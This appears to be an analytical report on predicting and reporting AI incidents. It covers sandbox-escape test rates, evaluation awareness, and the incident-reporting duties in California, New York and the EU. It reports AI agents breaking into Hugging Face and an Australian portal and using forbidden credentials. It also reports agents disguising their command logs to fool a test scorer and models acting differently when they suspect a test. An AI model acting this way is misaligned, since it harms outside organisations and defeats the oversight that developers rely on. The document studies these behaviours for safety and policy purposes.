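| A useless sign | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |

Case studies can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Even with the useless sign, journalists could write three accurate stories about companies that had a warning and then suffered a break-in. Readers would have to know about the 21 months in which the sign appeared and no break-in followed to see that it predicted little.

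The real version of this test would be difficult at the moment because developers that had no incident afterwards are hard to find. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models entered systems they shouldn't have. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* says Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. So the system cards that made Anthropic look risky in April weren't false alarms, but they can't show that the sign distinguishes one developer from another.

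The companies hold most of the missing data. METR has called on them to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A complete log would also cover the periods without incidents, which case studies leave out.

The 80 losses of control give a very rough idea of how such a log might be used. If the Hugging Face attack was the only event of its severity among them, about one loss of control in 80 (1.25%) became a major break-in. At that rate, most staff who let a test continue after a loss of control would see no major break-in and might conclude that losses of control are harmless.

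A 1.25% chance can still be high enough to act on. Suppose that pausing a test for two days costs $50,000 and a major break-in costs the company $20 million. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above 0.25%. Both costs are invented, and an ordinary security alert is probably much less serious than a confirmed loss of control. Still, the argument against continuing the test on 27 June holds even if nobody thought an attack likely, as long as pausing was cheap.

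### Do test results predict incidents?

Test results avoid some of the hindsight problem because developers record them before anything goes wrong. Anthropic, for example, places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

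The fall from 39% looks important. If customers run ten million sessions a month with a model, and one session in 100,000 gives it the same opportunity as the test does, the model gets 100 opportunities a month. At the rates in the test, a model like Mythos 5 would take 39 of them and one like Mythos 5.2 would take three. Even if models behave much better in real use than in the test, the ratio between them might hold.

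The difference between 3.3% and 3.1%, however, probably means nothing. A gap that small would be statistically significant only if each model were tested on about 60,000 scenarios.

No published evidence seems to show that such rates predict real incidents. Showing this would require test results for many models, the number of real sessions each model ran, and a count of real intrusions that didn't depend on how hard the developer looked. Three rates from one company can't establish a relationship, however large the differences between them. The intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July don't settle the question either, because they happened during testing and not in customers' sessions.

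The same doubt applies to OpenAI's test based on the break-in, which Sol often failed and Astra never failed. Sol had taken part in the real attack, so its high failure rate shows that the test can detect the behaviour. Only Astra's later record can show whether a low failure rate predicts safety.

### Models that suspect a test

The main reason to doubt these rates is that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

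If a model suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 scenarios, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaves perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations could be as high as 7% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% range), more than double the 3.1% from Anthropic's sandbox. The British figure comes from a different test, so the two numbers should not be combined directly, but a low overall rate is clearly compatible with a higher rate when a model suspects nothing.

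The fall from 39% may still be real, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it and behave as it would have anyway. Evaluators could publish separate rates for scenarios with and without signs of suspicion. Similar rates would make the results more believable, although this comparison would still miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

The Hugging Face attack also shows that suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents knew that they were in a test and wrote about the scorer at length, and this drove them to attack. They worked out how to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found small examples of this in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents were trying to get a high score in a hacking test, but the same interest in the score would lead a model to behave well in a test of good behaviour. Awareness of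 being tested can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of bad behaviour, depending on what the model thinks the evaluators want.

### Tests that come too late

Tests can also mislead by lagging behind what models can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, use a mathematical model to study how well testing tracks a danger that grows over time. In their simulations, testing can underestimate how dangerous current systems are, or detect that they have crossed a danger threshold only some time after they did. They attribute these failures partly to uncertainty about how AI abilities will develop and to competition between developers.

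A simplified example shows how an underestimate becomes a delay. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every D months and tests detect only a fraction f of it. The lag is then

lag = D × log₂(1/f).

If an ability doubles every four months, the estimate is four months out of date when tests detect half of it and eight months when they detect a quarter. A developer that launches a flagship model about every ten weeks, as Anthropic does, could release one or more models past the threshold before its tests detected this. These numbers are only illustrative, since Bova and colleagues built a theoretical model and didn't measure the lag at any company.

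Events in 2026 suggest that the lag is real. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the unwanted behaviour of the model that posted to GitHub. One likely reason is that the tests were too short. Earlier models gave up on posting to GitHub, but this one kept searching for an hour, so a ten-minute test would probably have found nothing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns more generally that short benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions. In the July attack, too, agents joined the message board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

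A forecaster should give more weight to a bad test result than to a good one. A 39% rate of taking forbidden credentials shows that a model will do so in at least some circumstances, whereas a 3% rate could mean that the model is safer, that it recognised the test, or that the test ended too soon.

### Near misses in aviation

Airlines have much longer records than AI developers, so researchers have been able to check whether minor incidents predict disasters. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) compared US airlines' rates of non-fatal incidents and accidents in the 1990s with passengers' risk of dying on their flights. The correlation was slightly negative, so a higher rate of non-fatal events did not predict a higher risk of death.

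One likely explanation is chance, because fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can make a careful airline look like the most dangerous. Another is that some airlines may report minor events more diligently, and diligent airlines may also be safer. The second explanation is especially relevant to AI, because developers mostly choose how much to disclose.

Companies can still learn what to repair from the details of near misses, even though a count can be a poor way to rank companies. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that US airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after those with no clear sign of danger. OpenAI's staff seem to have made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they traced the alert to a known hacking test, which gave them an innocent explanation,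 and let the test continue.

### Staff departures and safety grades

No study appears to have measured whether resignations of safety researchers predict incidents, though commentators often treat them as a warning sign. The best-known example came in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Hugging Face attack came 26 months later, too late for his departure to count as a useful warning. Researchers also leave for better pay or to start their own companies, so a fair count would need to separate those departures from protests.

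Nobody has measured how well safety grades predict incidents either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. All four companies have since reported that their models entered systems without permission, so a higher grade did not mean a company would avoid such incidents. The grades might still predict how many incidents a company has or how serious they are. But the index also gives credit for openness, and open companies disclose more incidents, so a good grade could predict more disclosed incidents.

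## Formal incident reports compared with forecasts

Requiring every developer to report the same things is one way to stop openness from counting against a company. California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws have so far given forecasters almost no usable data, because most of their reporting requirements apply only when there is severe harm and the reports stay confidential.

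### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
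- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

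Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked specificity. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned it closely with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier applying to "large frontier developers".

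The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. These include four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds details such as deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

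| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

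California also requires developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies the 72-hour reporting limit as one of the main differences between New York and California. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. They were writing before the final amendments, but if that wording survived, a developer that takes a month to make that determination would still have 72 hours afterward to report the incident.

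### What the public gets to see

A Californian report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's reports cover the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance training organisation. California exempts the reports from its public records law, on the grounds that releasing them could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

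The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in California's register of official reports. The register listed no summary in August 2026, and neither California nor the EU appears to have published even a count of the reports it has received.

Yearly summaries are slow. If the office publishes each one on 1 January, an incident it reviews in mid-January 2027 will first appear almost a year later, and the average wait will be about six months. The summaries may also leave out details that forecasters need. For example, a summary that reported "two incidents involving internal use" would help them estimate a statewide base rate but would not identify the developers involved.

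A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the serious events didn't meet the definition, or that developers failed to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, and it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would be less than 0.2% of their revenue.

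### Waiting for harm

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, and that the state said it didn't meet the reporting threshold. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception trigger also seems not to fit. Although some agents disguised the records of their commands, their target was mainly the test's scorer, and a report would also have required a materially higher catastrophic risk.

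Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that such gaps are built into the laws. Their main example is stolen weights. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights and uses them a year later to help make a weapon. The developer may notice the theft within hours, when police could still act on it, but SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. By the time anyone is hurt or killed, the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved. The paper quotes the definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports leaves out property damage, so it is even narrower than the one the paper criticises.

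The same problem arises with credible threats. If a model gives a user expert help with a biological weapon, the developer can see the conversation but not what the user does next, and the police might learn of an attack without learning about the conversation.

Europe's code may work better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the theft of model weights as an example. However, the code builds on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which Gomez and colleagues read as requiring harm in almost every case. It is therefore unclear whether developers must report a theft that has not yet caused harm.

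The paper identifies three other causes of missed incidents. Laws assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss many small harms with the same cause. Some thresholds are too vague to apply, and others are so high that they exclude moderate harm. Laws designed for single events are also hard to apply to continuing harms, such as chatbots worsening the mental health of a small share of users every week.

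### The proposed remedies

For the first problem, Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that developers must escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. They would reserve immediate escalation for dangers that leave little time to intervene, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and that no single organisation can ever fully see.

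Several of the other remedies come from finance. EU rules make financial firms combine computer failures that share a cause and judge them against measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses. For continuing harms, regulators could set a normal range for the rate of harm and require a report when the rate rises above it, much as banks monitor fraud. This would need agreed categories of harm and years of data from several developers, neither of which exists yet.

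The researchers tried their own eight-step procedure on ten cases, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. This is an encouraging start but a weak test, because the people who designed the procedure also applied it. Two of the escalations, for sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm, seem to have depended on judgement. Escalating a case for severity required a rating of at least 4 out of 5, but neither case reached 4 in any category of harm. The test also provides little evidence about precision, since the researchers didn't run the procedure on the hundreds of minor incidents that a regulator would receive.

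### Objections to wider duties

Officials could receive more minor reports than they can handle. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, warns that broad definitions of an incident create "excessive noise", while narrow ones leave out near misses.

The workload depends on what triggers a report. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the number that California says OpenAI admitted to, and each report took an official two days to assess, the work would take 800 working days, or about four full-time staff, which a state can afford. A duty to report every time an agent ignores an instruction would require far more staff, because popular agents run millions of sessions.

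Legal exposure is a stronger objection. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's complaint contrasts the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public with the more than 80 it admitted to investigators. Company lawyers who read the complaint will see that a state can use a company's admissions in a lawsuit against it. New York tried to reduce this risk. Berman and Oberfield say companies can qualify their reports by stating what was within their control and what was up to others.

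A law could bar courts from using a report as evidence, but if it also protected the underlying facts, victims might be unable to prove their case. Protecting only the report, while leaving logs and witnesses available to courts, seems a fair compromise, though companies would still have some reason to avoid investigating too closely.

Another set of state rules would also be politically contentious because it conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal standard, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Three different deadlines for the same incident would waste time during an emergency, although SB 53 lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead.

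OpenAI asked for a stronger California law in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover events that hadn't yet caused harm. But the quoted proposal doesn't mention reporting such conduct to anyone. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

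### The Medicare breach, day by day

The Medicare breach shows which delays a reporting law can shorten. The timeline below uses Australian dates from Information Age.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| Documentation until OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
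| Prime minister's office until the public knew | 19 to 24 September | 5 |
| Total | | 97 |

Many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, give the time from breach to email as 84 days. That is the number of days from 18 June, the breach's date in California, to 10 September, the email's date in Australia. With both dates in the same time zone, the gap is 83 days.

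More than half of the total delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. Only better monitoring could have shortened that part, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, whatever the reporting deadline.

OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later. The delay mattered even though OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so other attackers may have been able to use it for 88 days after the agent did.

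The agency added a shorter delay of its own, taking nine days to pass news of the email to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. An earlier email might have met the same delay.

If the three sets of rules had applied to the breach, and the clock had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | Deadline | Days before OpenAI's email | Would the breach have counted? |
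|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | No |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Probably not |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 | Arguable |

All three deadlines fell before the actual email, but probably none of the rules would have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, so most of SB 53 would not apply, and New York's amended law closely follows SB 53. The EU code comes closest to requiring a report, but a regulator would have had to accept that reading internal files and aggregate statistics was a "serious" breach, and that the rules covered an internal model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

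A report might not have reached Australia anyway. Under SB 53, developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the report to state bodies or the US government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments or require the developer to warn the victim. For a case like the Medicare one, requiring developers to tell the affected organisation within a few days would be more useful than any of these reports to regulators.

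OpenAI's disclosure rules, published six days after its email, don't clearly solve this either. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Announcing an unfixed flaw invites attacks, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the flaw's owner.

### Five sources compared

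The table sets formal reports beside the other sources of information about incidents.

| Source | Lead time or lag | Coverage | Who verifies it | Who can distort it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reports | Days after discovery for officials; up to a year or more for the public | Mostly deaths, injuries and enormous damage | Regulators, using mainly the developer's facts | Developers, by deciding what qualifies or not looking | Almost none, apart from some deception by models |
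| Market prices | Days before some releases; no record for incidents | Questions that attract traders | The exchange, under its resolution rule | Insiders, manipulators and anyone trading in a thin market | Only if a contract includes them |
| Forecasters' judgements | Years ahead, but vague about timing | Anything somebody thinks to ask | The platform or the question's author | Question writers, and participants who copy one another | Only if a question includes them |
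| Press reports | Hours to months after an incident | Newsworthy events at well-known companies | Reporters and editors | Sources with an agenda and company publicists | Some, through leaks and company disclosures |
| Incident databases | A day to more than a year after an incident | Mostly what the press has covered | Volunteers, staff or software | Editors' choices and waves of publicity | Some, listed as near harm or hazards |

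None of these sources would have given Services Australia a usable warning. The forecasts came early enough but were too general, and all the specific information came after the breach.

Formal reports have one advantage over the others in that a company can be punished for leaving something out. In principle, they could also cover incidents that no journalist knows about. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story, says that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. If the figures in California's complaint are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third of OpenAI's losses of control (27 out of 80). A law with a lower reporting threshold could reveal much of the rest.

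### How the sources depend on each other

The five sources are less independent than they appear in the table. An incident database mostly collects news stories, many news stories repeat a company's statement, and an exchange may cite those stories when it settles a contract. Matching accounts of an incident in three sources may therefore all come from one blog post.

Forecast questions depend most heavily on reports. A formal report could settle a question about a breach like Medicare's weeks sooner, but only if the forecasting platform can see it. Confidential reports can't settle a public question, and the officials who read them become new insiders who could bet on the outcome.

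Forecasters could predict how many critical safety incidents California's first yearly summary will count, and the published number would leave little room for dispute. But they would be predicting how developers apply the definition of a critical safety incident. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet that definition, so a low number seems likely however many agents escape.

Better reporting also raises the published count without any increase in harm. Suppose a developer has 80 losses of control in one year and publishes 27. The next year it has 60, but a new law requires it to publish 90% of them. The published count doubles to 54 even though the actual number fell by a quarter. A forecaster who extrapolated from the published counts would predict a growing danger, and one who expected the law to have no effect would badly underestimate the number of reports.

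Forecasters can anticipate this change because a law's starting date is public long before it applies. They should treat a new reporting duty as a break in the data and avoid fitting one trend across it. Regulators could help by asking developers to count the first year's incidents under both the old and the new definition. Reports should also state how many agent runs the company checked, because a company that checks twice as many runs will probably find more incidents.

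### Sharing near misses in confidence

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share safety information, including near misses, with one another, independent experts and governments. Only developers that contribute would receive other developers' information. Commercially sensitive details, such as plans for training runs, would go only to the government.

The experts at The Future Society's meeting suggested a similar division, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. According to the meeting summary, its recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus. Aviation is the usual precedent, and Gomez and colleagues cite its international rules, which require investigations of near misses in order to learn from them without assigning blame. They found no binding AI rules that require near-miss reports.

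The best argument for sharing near misses is that they can alert other companies to the same risk. If OpenAI had noticed its agent using a stranger's Hugging Face login in May and shared this, other developers could have checked whether their agents were doing the same, and exposed logins would have been an obvious thing to fix before July.

That "if" is also the main weakness of the argument, because OpenAI's own teams hadn't put the signs together, and developers can't share something that nobody has recognised. The rule that only contributing developers receive information would also have left out Hugging Face, the target. Such a scheme needs a separate way to warn potential victims, even if they have nothing to contribute.

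Companies might also submit trivial cases to the exchange to gain access to their rivals' serious ones. The organisers could require a minimum level of detail and check a sample of reports against internal logs. That would make the scheme less voluntary, but a purely voluntary one would probably attract mainly the developers that already disclose the most.

Confidential sharing has the drawback of telling outsiders nothing new, though they would lose little, because companies don't publish most near misses now. The organisers could reduce this drawback by publishing monthly counts for the whole industry, with the type of event and the number of runs checked but no company names. These counts would give forecasters their first regular data on near misses. They wouldn't help forecasters compare developers, but companies are much more likely to accept them than counts that name each company.

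### A standing early-warning council

A more ambitious idea is a permanent council that would read the confidential reports and use them to make forecasts. No such body seems to exist for AI incidents. It might include regulators, security staff from several developers and outside forecasters. Each month they would give probabilities for a fixed set of questions, such as whether any participating developer's AI agents will enter an outside system in the next 90 days.

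A council could notice patterns that no single company can see. Suppose three developers each have a certain kind of near miss about once every four months, at random. Each has a 22% chance of at least one in a given month, so a single case means little. The chance of three or more in total across the three companies in the same month is only about 4%. If that happened, the council would have reason to look for a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three use.

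A council could become a nuisance by raising too many false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a council that tracks 20 kinds of near miss would raise about 0.8 false alarms a month by chance alone. Waiting for four cases instead of three would reduce this to about one every seven months, but the council would miss some real patterns. The threshold could be lower for requests to check some logs than for requests to stop training.

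Companies might also stop reporting if the forecasts were published. If the probability of a break-in jumped from 5% to 30%, traders and journalists would try to work out which company had reported something. Keeping the forecasts secret would protect the companies but leave the public without a warning. The council could instead publish advice that doesn't reveal its source, such as telling websites to replace exposed logins, and release its probabilities a year later so that others could score them.

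A council would find it hard to be independent, because the people who understand these systems often work for the companies or soon will. *Trust but Verify* shows how closely connected the field is. One of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at the Californian office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Kolt and colleagues say governments will need time and talent to build the necessary expertise. Until they do, a council would rely on company staff to interpret reports about their own employers.

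It's also unclear whether the forecasts would be accurate, since nobody has shown that near misses at AI developers predict serious incidents. To find out, the council should include blocked attempts as well as successful break-ins in its questions, so that warnings can still be scored when companies act on them.

Near-miss sharing seems worth starting now, since companies could learn from the details even if the counts are useless for prediction. A council is riskier, so a trial would be sensible first. A few forecasters would read the shared reports for a year while a second group used only public sources, and both would answer the same questions. If the first group did no better, there would be little reason to make the council permanent.
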